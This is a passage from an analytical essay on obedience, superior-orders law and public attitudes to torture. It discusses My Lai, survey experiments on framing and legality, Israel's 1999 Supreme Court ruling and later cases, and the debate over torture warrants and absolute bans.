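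It is less clear what kind of reason it was. The psychologist David Funder complains in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders* that people still misunderstand what the studies showed about obedience. After all, 15 of the 40 refused. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued that those who went on did so largely because they believed they were helping a scientist with valuable work. On their reading, participants tended to stop when told bluntly that they had no choice.

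A soldier who pleads superior orders claims that his will gave way to another's. If he agreed with the purpose of the order, it gave him an opportunity more than it compelled him, and it excuses him less. Tyler makes a related criticism of Kelman and Hamilton, who mostly portray people in conflict with themselves. He thinks some of the officers at My Lai look more like ambitious employees who worked out what the organisation wanted and did it with enthusiasm. Meadlo, who wept as he fired, fits Kelman and Hamilton's account, but Tyler's better fits Calley, who told the court that he still did not feel wrong in what he had done.

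### Whether blame moves to the superior

Kelman would ask what the torturer and his superior are each responsible for, rather than which of them is responsible. The torturer is responsible for the pain he inflicts, and the superior for the policy, the order and the failure to supervise. Hamilton (1976) had already suggested that psychologists' theories of responsibility might be inadequate because they neglected how the presence of an authority changes responsibility.

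An experiment could show whether ordinary people divide a fixed amount of blame or add to it. Suppose one group reads that a soldier beat a prisoner on his own initiative, and rates the soldier's blame at 9 out of 10 and his commander's at 2, for poor supervision. A second group reads that the commander ordered the beating, and rates the soldier at 6 and the commander at 8. The soldier's rating is three points lower in the second group and the commander's is six points higher, so those readers have not simply moved a fixed amount of blame from one man to the other. If the soldier's rating had stayed at 9, they would have blamed the commander more without blaming the soldier any less.

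The researcher should also ask whether the beating was wrong, because people may blame the soldier less but still condemn the act just as strongly. Some stories should say that the soldier faced prison if he refused, or that the commander had evidence about the prisoner that he could not share. Otherwise participants could blame the soldier less because they guessed that one of these was true. Gallup asked only one question about Calley, so its poll could not distinguish these possibilities.

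The purpose of the war may affect judgements of soldiers as much as their orders do. *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (Sagan and Valentino, 2019) found that about half of Americans would leave soldiers unpunished for a massacre if they had been fighting for a just cause. In the study, 750 adults each read one of five invented news articles about a war between imaginary countries (Stanford News, 2019). None of the soldiers was American, so national loyalty cannot explain the leniency. Sagan had thought that Americans were too forgiving only of their own forces, but now thinks they give "moral license to anybody that they think is fighting on a just side".

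That offers another explanation of the support for Calley. People who believed in the war may have excused him because of its purpose, whatever Medina had ordered. But the evidence is limited. With about 150 readers for each article, two groups would have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and Keohane (2019), in *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome*, recommends repeating the survey before drawing broad conclusions from it. As with the ANC's prisoners, a just cause is little evidence that the victims had done anything wrong.

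### The rule on superior orders

The law is stricter with torturers than most Americans were with Calley. Under Article 2(3) of the Convention against Torture, an order from a superior or a public authority "may not be invoked as a justification of torture". Kelman traces the principle to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Subordinates must consider whether an order is legal, and disobey it if they know or should know that it isn't.

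In contrast, the current American military rule, quoted in War on the Rocks, gives a soldier who acted on orders a defence unless he knew they were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The two rules can be consistent, because a justification makes an act permissible while an excuse only reduces the blame for it. They also give the same result when the act is obviously torture.

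Calley's lawyers argued for a more forgiving test, under which an order would excuse a soldier unless its illegality would be obvious to someone of "the commonest understanding". Otherwise, they said, a slow-witted soldier might face death for disobeying and an equally severe punishment for obeying. The appeal court thought the choice of test made no difference to Calley, because even the most ignorant man in the army would have to be presumed to know that he could not kill these people. Calley had also admitted knowing that soldiers were supposed to treat prisoners with respect.

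Some cases are harder to judge than Calley's. In *Obeying Orders*, a study of military law, Osiel (1998) lists three things that can make an order's illegality obvious: irregular procedure, the moral gravity of the act and the clarity of the legal ban. He notes that they often conflict. Suppose an interrogator receives a signed order to keep a prisoner awake for a week, along with a memo saying that this is not torture. The procedure is regular, but the harm is grave, and the memo makes the ban look less clear than it is. According to Kelman, memos in the upper ranks of the US government after 2001 did define torture so narrowly that many painful methods became permissible. A guard who relied on such advice has a better excuse than Calley had.

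A test based on what an ordinary soldier would know is also weak because the more often an army commits a crime, the easier it is for each soldier to say that the order did not seem unusual. The lawyer Telford Taylor, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, came close to making this point in 1971. Time quotes his argument that an order to kill the villagers was so flagrantly unlawful that Calley could hardly have taken it seriously unless it fitted what he had already seen in the army. In that case, Taylor thought, Calley could have killed them without any order. A court can avoid this weakness by asking what soldiers ought to know instead of what they have got used to, as the appeal court in effect did.

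Lawyers also disagree about how much a strict rule can achieve. Minow (2007), in *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, uses Milgram's work and other psychology to argue that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to prevent atrocities. She expects little from restricting the defence and only small gains from training. She would focus more on preventing bad orders, for instance by bringing legal analysis into the command of platoons.

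A survey of US troops, which its researchers describe in Asia Times, gives some reason to think that reminders of the duty to disobey unlawful orders help. Between a third and a half of the troops said they would disobey orders such as torturing prisoners or shooting civilians. When the first question was whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city full of civilians, 69% said yes. Among those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56% said yes. This resembles a framing effect, since both groups considered the same order, but the legal duty is relevant to the decision. It is unclear whether the reminder would make as much difference with an officer shouting at them, given how badly the psychiatrists predicted what Milgram's participants would do.

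## Telling people that torture is illegal or officially approved

The American troops who first thought about their duty to disobey unlawful orders became less willing to bomb a city. Soldiers have a personal reason to care about the law, since a court might punish them for obeying such orders. Most people who answer a poll about torture will never have to carry it out, so if a reminder that torture is illegal changes their answers, it is probably because of what they infer about the act or the people who do it.

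For *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace asked 2,817 American adults about torturing prisoners in wartime. About 41% of those with a view supported it. Telling participants that torture would break treaties the United States had signed lowered support by 6 percentage points. If about half of them received this information, the difference has a standard error of roughly two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This modest effect implies that the information changed the answer of about one in seven people who would otherwise have supported torture.

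Wallace also varied whether the enemy were regular soldiers or irregular fighters, such as insurgents, and whether they abused American prisoners. The legal information had its strongest effect where the pressure to torture was greatest. This is surprising, because one might expect people to forget about treaties when they are most frightened or angry.

One possible reason is that the information was new to more people in those situations. The Bush administration had argued that captured Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters did not qualify as prisoners of war, and readers who remembered this could easily have thought that no treaty protected irregular fighters from torture. They might also have assumed that a treaty lapses once the enemy breaks it, as many agreements do.

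Part of the difference could also be arithmetic. Suppose the information changes the mind of one supporter in seven, whatever the situation. If 20% of people support torture in a calm situation, support falls by about three percentage points, but if 50% support it in a tense one, support falls by about seven. Telling people about the law would then seem to matter more in the tense situation, even though the same share of supporters changed their minds in both.

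Wallace's second survey varied the treaty itself. Political scientists compare international agreements by how strongly they bind the states that sign them (obligation), how specifically they define what is forbidden (precision), and how much enforcement they leave to outsiders such as a court (delegation). Precision and delegation affected people's views of torture much more than obligation, which made little difference.

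The weak effect of obligation counts against a simple explanation of the first survey, that people think a country should keep any promise it makes. If they thought that, a binding promise should have mattered more to them than a loose one. The effect of delegation suggests that they were thinking partly about who would enforce the rules. But participants' political ideology also had a strong influence, in a direction that depended on the agreement's design, so some of them may have been reacting to the idea of foreigners judging Americans.

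### Experiments that disagree about the law

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg got a different result in *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture* (2016). They gave some Americans the argument that torture violates international law and others the argument that it violates the US Constitution. A bare majority of the control group, who read neither argument, supported torture. Neither argument reduced support by a statistically significant amount.

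The constitutional result is more striking because Americans who don't care about treaties may still revere the Constitution. If people simply defer to laws they respect, the constitutional argument should have worked at least as well as Wallace's.

However, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the law had no effect. With 500 people in each group, for example, the estimated difference in support would have a standard error of about three points, so a study would detect a real fall of six points a little less than half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 1,100 people in each group.

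Other evidence suggests that the effect is real but usually small. In the 2019 Ipsos survey for the ICRC, support for torture was only four points lower among people reminded that international agreements ban it, but with about 8,000 people in each half of the sample, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a review of this research, reports that arguments from international law or norms moved American opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 points in multiple studies of various policies. Wallace's six points are near the bottom of that range.

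The difference could also come from what participants already knew. Torture had been in the news for more than a decade when Chilton and Versteeg published their results, and a reminder that it is illegal wouldn't change the view of someone who had already taken that into account. How the experimenters presented the law may also matter. Wallace told participants that the United States had signed the treaties, which is hard to dispute, but people who read an argument that torture is illegal can reject it, especially if they remember that government lawyers did.

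Wallace's *International law and the public* (2024) offers further analysis of survey experiments on this question. Its chapter on torture, *From Law to Preferences I*, concludes that information about international law can significantly affect attitudes to torture, even when national security is at stake. Much like the 2013 article, the book examines the effects of law, then of different kinds of agreement, and then the conditions under which they matter. Because the book and the article share an author and an approach, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from another team would be.

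Surveys outside the United States also fit the idea that legal knowledge reduces support for abuse. In *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?*, Wallace found that, in several countries at war or recovering from it, people with more exposure to the laws of war were less supportive of wartime abuses. This correlation doesn't show that the exposure reduced their support. People who already dislike cruelty may be more interested in learning the laws against it, and aid workers may be more likely to explain those laws in some places than in others.

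### The CIA programme and its pollsters

None of these experiments told people that torture was *legal*. American pollsters have unintentionally come closer by asking about a programme the government had approved.

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and questioned some of them using what the government called "enhanced interrogation techniques". These included sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a restrained prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of torture in fighting terrorism have been mixed* (2014), the practices continued for years under President George W. Bush.

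Justice Department lawyers had approved the techniques, partly by defining torture very narrowly. *Measuring Support for Torture* describes one of their standards as the level of pain associated with death or organ failure. It cites the objection that neither involves any particular level of pain. President Obama banned the techniques in January 2009. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings on the programme in December 2014.

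In one of several polls that followed, Pew found that 51% of Americans said the CIA's methods had been justified and 29% said they had not. One headline read "Let's Not Kid Ourselves: Most Americans are Fine with Torture". Blauwkamp, Rowling and Pettit (2018), in *Are Americans really okay with torture?*, doubted this conclusion and ran an experiment to test how far the answers depended on the question.

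Respondents were given slightly different descriptions of the policy. Some versions referred to the 9/11 attacks, linked the policy to the Bush administration, named the tactics that interrogators had used on detainees, or stressed the consequences for American interests abroad. Responses ranged from slim support to substantial opposition, depending on the version. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* summarises that references to terrorism, especially 9/11, raised support, while explicit references to the methods lowered it. The summary does not list the link to the Bush administration among the things that changed opinion.

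Naming the administration is a poor test of official approval because people also learn which party gave the approval. Suppose a survey has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and mentioning Bush raises support by ten points among Republicans and lowers it by ten among Democrats. The two shifts would cancel out in the average. To measure the effect of approval itself, a researcher would have to report the parties separately, and preferably include a version in which a Democratic president approved the same techniques.

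The history of American opinion also suggests that partisanship matters more than whether the current government approves. *U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues, examined 32 polls and found that most Americans opposed torture throughout Bush's presidency. A majority supported it only after Obama took office and banned the CIA's techniques. According to *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, later work by three of these researchers attributes the rise mainly to Republicans and, to a lesser extent, to independents. If people followed official policy, support should have fallen when the policy ended. Republicans may instead have been defending a former president of their own party against his successor.

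The effect of naming the methods is easier to interpret. People who hear only that officials approved a CIA programme have to guess what the interrogators did, and they may assume officials wouldn't approve anything very severe. Learning about the waterboarding corrects that assumption. This would also explain why, in the YouGov poll from the same month, few Americans ruled out torture altogether but hardly any accepted rectal feeding.

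The Conversation's *Americans are deeply divided about torture* rejects the claim that Americans are fine with torture. It cites earlier polling in which 81% opposed electric shocks and between 58% and 81%, depending on the poll, opposed waterboarding. The article also argues against counting people who say torture is "rarely" justified as supporters, because the public seldom accepts moral absolutes. That is reasonable if the question is whether people like the CIA's programme, but someone who answers "rarely" does not think torture must never happen.

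People can also oppose a method for reasons other than opposition to torture. Of the methods Gallup asked about in 2005, Americans were least willing to approve of letting female interrogators make physical contact with Muslim men during religious observances that forbid it. Threatening prisoners with dogs and forcing their heads underwater both had more support. *Measuring Support for Torture* points out that someone can object to the contact because she thinks interrogators should respect religion, without thinking it is torture.

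### Calling it enhanced interrogation

The government's name for the techniques, "enhanced interrogation", may have helped to make them acceptable. In an experiment by Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski, people were less supportive of practices for extracting information from terrorist suspects when the researchers called the practices "torture" rather than "enhanced interrogation" (Ohio University, 2019).

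A reader can learn something about interrogation practices from the name they are given. Under the Convention, torture is a crime that no emergency excuses, so a reader who sees the word may conclude that the practices are illegal, or that they hurt more than she had thought. "Enhanced interrogation" is an official phrase, and suggests that somebody in authority has looked at the practices and decided they are not torture. If she judges the same practices differently under the two names, this looks like a framing effect, but she is making a mistake only if she already knew exactly what the interrogators did and what the law said about it.

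Pollsters could find out more by asking the same people whether a practice is torture and whether the government should be allowed to use it. CNN and the polling firm ORC wrote good versions of both questions about waterboarding, but *Measuring Support for Torture* notes that they asked each half of their sample only one of the questions. So their poll cannot show how many people accept waterboarding because they think it isn't torture, and how many call it torture and accept it anyway. Only the first group should change their minds on learning that it is torture.

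### An old practice or a new one

People can also regard torture as normal because it has gone on for a long time, whether or not it is legal. In *Status quo framing increases support for torture* (2009), the psychologist Christian Crandall and three colleagues described torture to some people as a long-standing practice and to others as a new one. Those told it was long-standing accepted it more. According to a psychology researcher's blog post, *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), the long-standing version presented torture as something "our soldiers" had already done.

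Psychologists have found a similar preference for existing things in many other areas. People often assume that an arrangement is good simply because it exists, and the longer it has lasted, the better they tend to think it is. They may think someone would have stopped it by now if it were harmful, and so examine a proposed change more closely than what they already have.

Torture's long history is poor evidence in its favour. It is better evidence that governments can hide torture or get away with it. A bridge's age is a sensible guide to its quality, because a badly built one would probably have fallen down within a century. But a secret practice can last for decades without anyone outside examining it, and the people best placed to report what goes wrong are prisoners whom nobody believes or interrogators who would incriminate themselves.

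Describing torture as an old practice also changes the facts of the story. An old practice has had more victims than a new one, which makes it worse in one way, but its torturers have had more time to learn from their mistakes. A reader who excuses it because she expects experienced interrogators to do less damage is responding to these facts as well as the wording. American readers may also be reluctant to condemn an old practice by American soldiers, because that means condemning many more of their compatriots.

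### What people might infer from approval

When people learn that torture is legal or officially approved, they might infer that it is right, that someone controls it, or that others accept it. One of these can be true without the others. Parliament might legalise torture with strict safeguards even though most voters oppose it as wrong. An army might torture illegally and without safeguards while most of the public supports it.

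A reader who learns that torture is illegal may instead conclude that it is wrong, that anyone who does it is out of control, or that most people condemn it. The table gives examples of inferences people might draw from the information in these experiments.

| What people learn | About right and wrong | About control | About what others accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture breaks treaties the country signed | Governments considered it and judged it wrong | The torturers are ignoring the rules | Other countries condemn it |
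| Torture is a long-standing practice | Someone would have stopped it if it were wrong | The torturers have training and experience | Commanders and voters have put up with it |
| The Bush administration was responsible | Elected leaders thought it necessary | Senior officials and lawyers set limits | Many Republicans accept it |
| The practice is "enhanced interrogation" | It isn't bad enough to be torture | Interrogators follow a set procedure | Respectable people defend it |

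The main comparisons in these experiments can't show which of the three inferences people made, because each piece of information could support all of them. Wallace's second survey comes closest to separating them, because it varied who would enforce a treaty (delegation). If delegation changes people's views while obligation hardly does, they may care more about control than about the moral authority of a promise. But a treaty with its own court may also make people think that other countries take the ban seriously, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of control.

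People who infer control from approval are relying on background assumptions about how officials behave. The CIA programme is a bad precedent for them. The Senate committee's report found that interrogators had used techniques that neither the Justice Department nor CIA headquarters had approved. It also found that at least 26 of the 119 known detainees did not meet the government's own standard for detention. That is 22%, more than twice the error rate of the trusted service in the invented bomb example, and it covers only the mistakes that the committee could identify. (Interrogators did not use the enhanced techniques on all 119.)

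Inferences about what others accept can be just as unreliable. Gronke and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of Americans overestimated national support for torture, and that the strongest supporters of torture overestimated by the most. Someone who objects less to torture because she thinks most people accept it may therefore be wrong about the majority. News reports that most Americans are fine with torture could make this worse.

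Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, studied how opponents of torture respond when a majority of their group supports it. Those who opposed it out of strong moral conviction were better at resisting the majority. This suggests that learning what others accept mostly affects people who oppose torture for other reasons, such as doubts about whether it works. Future studies could test whether moral conviction also helps people resist an official's assurance that torture is legal.

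Ordinary polls can mix all these influences in a single question. In a large American election survey in 2006, quoted in *Measuring Support for Torture*, pollsters told respondents that some people say "torture is immoral" and that the United States should abide by the UN Convention. They then said that other people want to keep torture as an option to prevent attacks. Respondents who agreed with the first group might have been influenced by morality, the treaty or the knowledge that other people shared that view, and the pollsters could not tell which.

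Asking about torture in a survey may suggest that it is an acceptable option, since pollsters don't usually ask whether the government should do something unthinkable. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen's *Breaking Bad?* tested whether survey experiments about violating the laws of war can change how Americans understand those laws. If asking about torture without mentioning the law makes some people think it is legal, then part of the six-point difference in Wallace's comparison comes from the legal reminder undoing that effect.

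A better experiment would use an imaginary country and vary legality, oversight and public opinion separately. Readers would learn either that keeping suspects awake for days is legal there or that it is illegal but the police do it anyway. Half of each group would read that independent inspectors watch every interrogation and can stop it, and the other half that there are no inspectors. Some readers would also read that three quarters of citizens support the practice, and others that only a quarter do. A further group would learn nothing about inspectors or public opinion, as in a normal poll.

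If legality mattered only to readers who learned nothing else, those readers would seem to be using it as evidence of control or public support. If it still mattered when the story specified both, readers might think the lawmakers had good moral reasons, or they might just think that officials should obey the law. The researcher could distinguish these last two explanations by telling some readers that the practice is legal only because of a drafting error. An official who keeps a suspect awake under that law is still obeying it, but nobody could take the error as evidence that lawmakers thought the practice was right.

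## The officer who acts alone and the state that authorises: Israel's 1999 ruling

From 1987 to 1999 the Israeli government approved the use of painful interrogation methods by its domestic security service, the Shin Bet (now officially the Israel Security Agency), though no statute allowed them. When Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the methods in 1999, the main question was whether an interrogator who might escape punishment for hurting a captive in an emergency could also be given permission in advance.

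### "Moderate physical pressure"

The approval followed a commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court. In 1987 the commission concluded that when lives depended on getting information, an interrogator could apply "a moderate degree of physical pressure", which it distinguished from torture. If prosecuted, he could rely on the necessity defence, arguing after the act that breaking the law had been the only way to prevent a greater harm. The commission put its detailed instructions in a secret part of the report, and the government approved its recommendations.

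Israel's Supreme Court described the system that grew out of this in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). A committee of ministers had approved the service's rules, which specified how senior an officer had to be to authorise physical methods. The harshest was shaking, in which an interrogator jerked a suspect's upper body so that his head swung rapidly. One man had died after being shaken. In the "Shabach" position, a suspect waited for hours on a low chair that sloped forward, with his hands tied behind him, a sack over his head and loud music playing. The state said the sack and the music kept suspects from communicating with one another, and promised to look for a "ventilated" sack.

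### What the court decided

The state argued that an act done out of necessity is not a crime, because it is the lesser evil and society should want people to do it. If so, superiors could tell interrogators beforehand when the conditions for necessity were met, and the service's rules were lawful.

Aharon Barak, the court's president, was prepared to assume that an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb could plead necessity at his trial. But he denied that the defence gave the service authority to make rules. It covers an individual's "improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", whereas authority works through general rules made in advance. Under Israeli law, officials also need a statute before they may infringe someone's rights.

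The same distinction applies to less terrible acts. Someone who smashes a shop window to reach a fire extinguisher could plead necessity, but a fire brigade that wanted to smash windows every week would need a law setting out who decides and who pays for the damage.

All nine judges agreed that the methods were illegal. Shin Bet interrogators had the same powers as ordinary policemen, so they could question a suspect for so long that he missed sleep, but they could not keep him awake to break him. Parliament could still pass a law permitting physical methods if the law met constitutional requirements. The Attorney General could also draw up guidelines on when not to prosecute interrogators who claimed necessity.

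One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, found it hard to accept that the state should be helpless in ticking bomb cases. He wanted to suspend the judgment for a year, during which the service could use exceptional methods in such cases if the Attorney General explicitly approved. None of the other judges joined him. Under his proposal, the service would still have received permission in advance, but from a more senior official.

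The petitioners disagreed about the ticking bomb. Some thought force was wrong whatever the consequences. Others thought it might be acceptable in that case but said the service used it in many others. But all distinguished between escaping punishment afterwards and having permission beforehand.

Barak made one concession that weakened the distinction. The statute covers acts that are "immediately necessary", which he took to mean that the act must be urgent, even if the danger is not. The bomb might not be due to explode for several weeks, as long as it was certain to explode and there was no other way to stop it. This reading is reasonable, since today may be the only chance to learn where the bomb is. But an interrogator with weeks to spare has time to ask his superiors, and what he does after asking them is hard to call improvised.

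### How superiors came back into the decision

The Shin Bet cancelled its permission procedure after the ruling. Seven weeks later the Attorney General, Elyakim Rubinstein, published the guidelines that Barak had allowed for. Rubinstein would review each case afterwards, considering the danger, the alternatives and whether the force was proportionate. He would also consider "the levels that approved the act", and he thought the service should have internal rules on consultation and permissions. The interrogator was supposed to act on his own responsibility, yet his superiors' approval could now help him avoid prosecution.

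The court upheld this arrangement in two later cases. In *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (2017), the Palestinian detainee Asad Abu Ghosh asked the court to order a criminal investigation of his interrogators, and it refused. Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, called the result a judicially sanctioned "license to torture" (Scoop, 2018). But the Israel Democracy Institute points out that the Attorney General's guidelines explicitly prohibit torture, and that the court affirmed them in this case. On that view, necessity can protect only interrogators whose methods fall short of torture.

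The second case, *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (Supreme Court of Israel, 2018), shows how much depends on that classification. In September 2012 the Shin Bet suspected Firas Tbeish of knowing where Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, stored weapons. After about a week of questioning, interrogators used what the state called "special means" on two days. Tbeish then gave information that led to a large number of weapons and helped the service question another man, who admitted planning a kidnapping.

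Tbeish said the interrogators had beaten him, bent him backwards over a chair and shaken him until he passed out. The interrogators denied most of this. The judges heard a description of the special means in a closed session without Tbeish or his lawyers, and accepted that the methods were far milder than he claimed. They also noted that he had refused a lie detector test, and that three days after the last use of special means he had told a military court he had no health problems. They concluded that he had not shown that his treatment was torture. The methods are still secret, so anyone else judging the case has to decide whether to trust the people who described them.

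The ruling also made necessity easier to claim. The court thought it enough that Tbeish and his associates intended to use the weapons in attacks, even though nobody knew when or exactly where. Justice Isaac Amit acknowledged that this was not a classic ticking-bomb case. The main opinion added that some legal theories treat necessity as making the act itself right, whereas Barak had said the defence only lets the person escape criminal liability.

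Tbeish's lawyers objected that letting interrogators consult superiors turned an emergency defence into a system. The judges answered that the 1999 ruling forbade general instructions, not advice about a particular suspect. They thought consultation would protect suspects, because senior officers know more, can impose limits and could face prosecution. Justice David Mintz wrote that the difference between "an immediate act and a spontaneous one" left room for consultation.

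A superior may stop a frightened interrogator from making a mistake, but his approval also reassures the interrogator that he won't face the consequences alone, as an order can reassure a soldier. Consultation could therefore make each decision more careful and still lead to more of them. The state told the court that its interrogators had relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of terrorism interrogations, a figure that outsiders cannot check. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, says the decision "further dilutes" the 1999 framework. Schiemann (2019) states his view in his title, *Institutionalizing torture in Israel*.

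*It's now even more official torture is legal in Israel*, published by the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), argues that the Supreme Court created the system with its 1999 ruling. That is partly fair, because the court invited the Attorney General to write guidelines and loosened the test of urgency. But it also refused to let anyone authorise the methods beforehand.

In September 2022 the court rejected an appeal from a man who had confessed after such an interrogation. Amiram Ben Uliel, a Jewish Israeli, had been convicted of murdering three members of a Palestinian family in a 2015 firebombing. According to Feldman (2022), one of his lawyers, the Shin Bet had used special means on him at intervals over about seven hours one night. In *Interrogation under torture produces false confessions* (2022), the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel says that he confessed 36 hours after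 the torture and that his conviction rested on that confession. Feldman, who had also represented petitioners in the 1999 case, wrote that he had been wrong to think it had ended the extraction of confessions by torture.

The Public Committee is best known for representing Palestinians, but it objected here to the torture of a man convicted of killing Palestinians. That comes close to passing a role-reversal test in real life. The case also shows the limits of the necessity defence, which can excuse force used to prevent an attack but not force used to solve a past crime. The Israel Democracy Institute raised the concern that the interrogators' main purpose had been to build the criminal case.

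In November 2026 the Public Committee published a report on complaints against the Shin Bet from 2016 to 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Report accuses Israel of using torture to secure Palestinian convictions* says that in most of the cases detainees reportedly confessed under torture or other unlawful treatment. The Jerusalem Post's *Rights group accuses Shin Bet watchdog of whitewashing torture of Palestinians* reports that the justice ministry unit that examines such complaints has reprimanded interrogators or demanded changes in procedure in dozens of cases since 2014. A reprimand is a much smaller risk for an interrogator than the trial Barak had in mind.

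### Bill Clinton and the agent who acts alone

In a 2007 remark about *24*, Bill Clinton expressed a preference much like Barak's. According to Delehanty and Kearns, he thought real agents might decide for themselves to torture, and that this would be better than making torture public policy. In support, he cited Jack Bauer's success when Bauer acts alone and "is prepared to live with the consequences".

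The second half of the remark is evidence only about television. A thriller needs a hero who breaks rules, because an episode in which an agent applied for approval, got it and found the bomb would be dull. The political plot also depends on the president's decisions causing trouble. But Clinton's preference about policy doesn't have to come from the series. After eight years as president, he could have had his own reasons to expect that officials would stretch any permission he gave them.

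Reversing the plot would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a president approves the torture of one man, the interrogators find the bomb, and they never torture again. In the next episode, Bauer acts alone and tortures an innocent man. A viewer who now prefers presidential approval was relying on the plot. A viewer who still wants the law to forbid torture probably distrusts institutions, and would call the new episodes unrealistic.

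Clinton's phrase about consequences also contains a better argument than the plot does. An officer who expects to go to prison has a strong reason not to torture unless he is very sure. The threat of a trial could therefore prevent torture in doubtful cases without a written rule. But an officer can be very sure and still be wrong. The threat also works only if prosecution is a real possibility. Lawfare, writing about the Tbeish decision, described another case as the first criminal investigation ever opened against Shin Bet interrogators.

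### Why forgiving one officer doesn't justify a rule

Suppose an officer tortures a bomber, finds the bomb and saves a school. Many people would want a court to be lenient with him. A law allowing what he did would also apply to many interrogations that differ from his, so the wish for leniency does not by itself justify such a law.

The officer's case is a selected one, because people judge it after learning that he was right. Mayerfeld notes that when torture produces information, it proves that the captive had it, which creates the illusion that the interrogators knew this all along. They may have been just as sure about other captives who had nothing to tell them. The 1999 judgment includes such a case, that of Abd al-Rahman Ganimat, a petitioner who took part in the bombing of a Tel Aviv café that killed three women. After the interrogation of his cell, the authorities found an identical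 bomb in his village. That discovery can't show how many other men the service shook or tied to chairs without learning anything useful.

A permission has to cover those men too, and even a small error rate can produce many of them. Suppose a service arrests 1,000 suspects, ten of whom know about a coming attack. It picks out 90% of those who know, but also 5% of those who don't.

| | Know about an attack | Know nothing |
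|---|---|---|
| Suspects arrested | 10 | 990 |
| Suspects the service would torture | 9 | about 50 |

About 85% of the people tortured would know nothing, even though the service judges 95% of suspects correctly. These figures are hypothetical, but the real proportion may be higher. Mayerfeld cites an estimate by the political scientist Darius Rejali that in the Battle of Algiers the French tortured at least 15 innocent people for every member of the Algerian independence movement.

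An institution also prepares, which a lone officer in a sudden emergency cannot do. Someone at the Shin Bet had to provide a chair with a sloping seat, decide how long a suspect should sit on it, and teach new interrogators the position. The state's search for a ventilated sack suggests it expected more suspects to wear one. Once a service has the equipment and trained staff, using them is a much smaller decision than the one the lone officer faced.

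The practice can then spread to cases less and less like the original. In 2007 the Public Committee described the torture of eight Palestinians. According to Mayerfeld, the government answered five of the complaints with the same standard wording about serious attacks in the very near future. Prosecutors later charged four of those five men, but none with planning a future attack. This suggests that officials had come to use the language of the ticking bomb for ordinary security cases, though it doesn't prove that there was no danger, because prosecutors may have had secret evidence that they couldn't use in court.

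A person can consistently pardon an officer who has tortured and refuse to authorise the next officer to do it. But if interrogators know that the Attorney General will close the file whenever their superiors agreed, they have most of the advance permission that the 1999 ruling denied them.

### Warrants, secret exceptions and a complete ban

The lawyer Alan Dershowitz wants any permission to torture to be given openly. *Heaven*, Charles Fried's essay defending an absolute moral ban on torture, summarises his argument. Dershowitz thinks that torture will sometimes be justified and that officials will use it whether or not the law allows it, so requiring a judge's warrant is the best way to keep it from spreading. The warrant would make the order accountable, because a particular judge would have approved it on stated grounds.

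Warrants could reduce mistakes, though in an emergency the judge would probably hear only the interrogators' side. They could also make torture more common. If officers now torture 20 people a year and are wrong about half of them, they torture ten innocent people. If judges cut the error rate to a quarter but officers obtain 60 warrants, they torture 15. Fried objects that abuse spread under the Bush administration even though its techniques had approval from the highest levels of government, which is surely harder to get than a magistrate's signature. The comparison is imperfect, because those officials wanted the programme to succeed and a judge might not.

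Richard Posner, an American judge, preferred to ban torture outright and make unacknowledged exceptions in rare cases, because he thought any regular procedure would lead to overuse. This avoids giving permission, but nobody can check unacknowledged exceptions. It also gives up the trial, where Barak's officer had to answer for his decision.

Warrants would also change what judges do. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues, in Fried's summary, that law which allows torture "becomes corrupted in its essence". One way to understand this is to imagine a judge who signs a torture warrant in the morning and decides in the afternoon whether a prisoner confessed freely. Prisoners rely on courts to protect them from interrogators, but this judge has authorised interrogators to torture. If Waldron is right, even a warrant system that made no mistakes would damage the law. Fried points out, though,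 that Waldron's argument is about law and leaves open whether an individual who broke the law might be justified.

McMahan answers that question with a qualified yes, but wants the law to ban torture completely. He says that if everyone obeyed the law on torture exactly, it should permit the rare cases in which the captive is liable, the stakes are high and there is little doubt. In reality, officials judge their own cases, people with unjust aims usually think them just, and states protect their torturers. Any legal exception would therefore help many more wrongful torturers than rightful ones. One country also could not keep an exception for itself and deny it to others, which McMahan compares to preaching vegetarianism while eating a steak.

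McMahan's proposed ban is stricter than Barak's ruling. He argues that a state should not train interrogators in torture or equip them for it, and should punish them harshly if they torture, even if a superior approved. The law might therefore punish someone who did nothing morally wrong. McMahan accepts that a ban will sometimes lead to innocent deaths, and compares it to gun control, which leaves a few people without the weapon that would have saved them but makes everyone safer overall. He doesn't expect the ban to stop anyone in a true ticking bomb case, because an officer who could save a city would not look to the law for guidance.

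Mayerfeld replies that McMahan's reasons for banning torture legally also count against permitting it morally. If officials can't be trusted with a legal exception, he argues, they can't be trusted with a moral one, particularly if most of their colleagues also believe in it. His example is James Marks, a retired American general, who told CNN that torture should be against the law as a policy. Asked whether he would torture a prisoner to save a soldier or stop a bomb, Marks said, "I'd stick a knife in somebody's thigh in a heartbeat."

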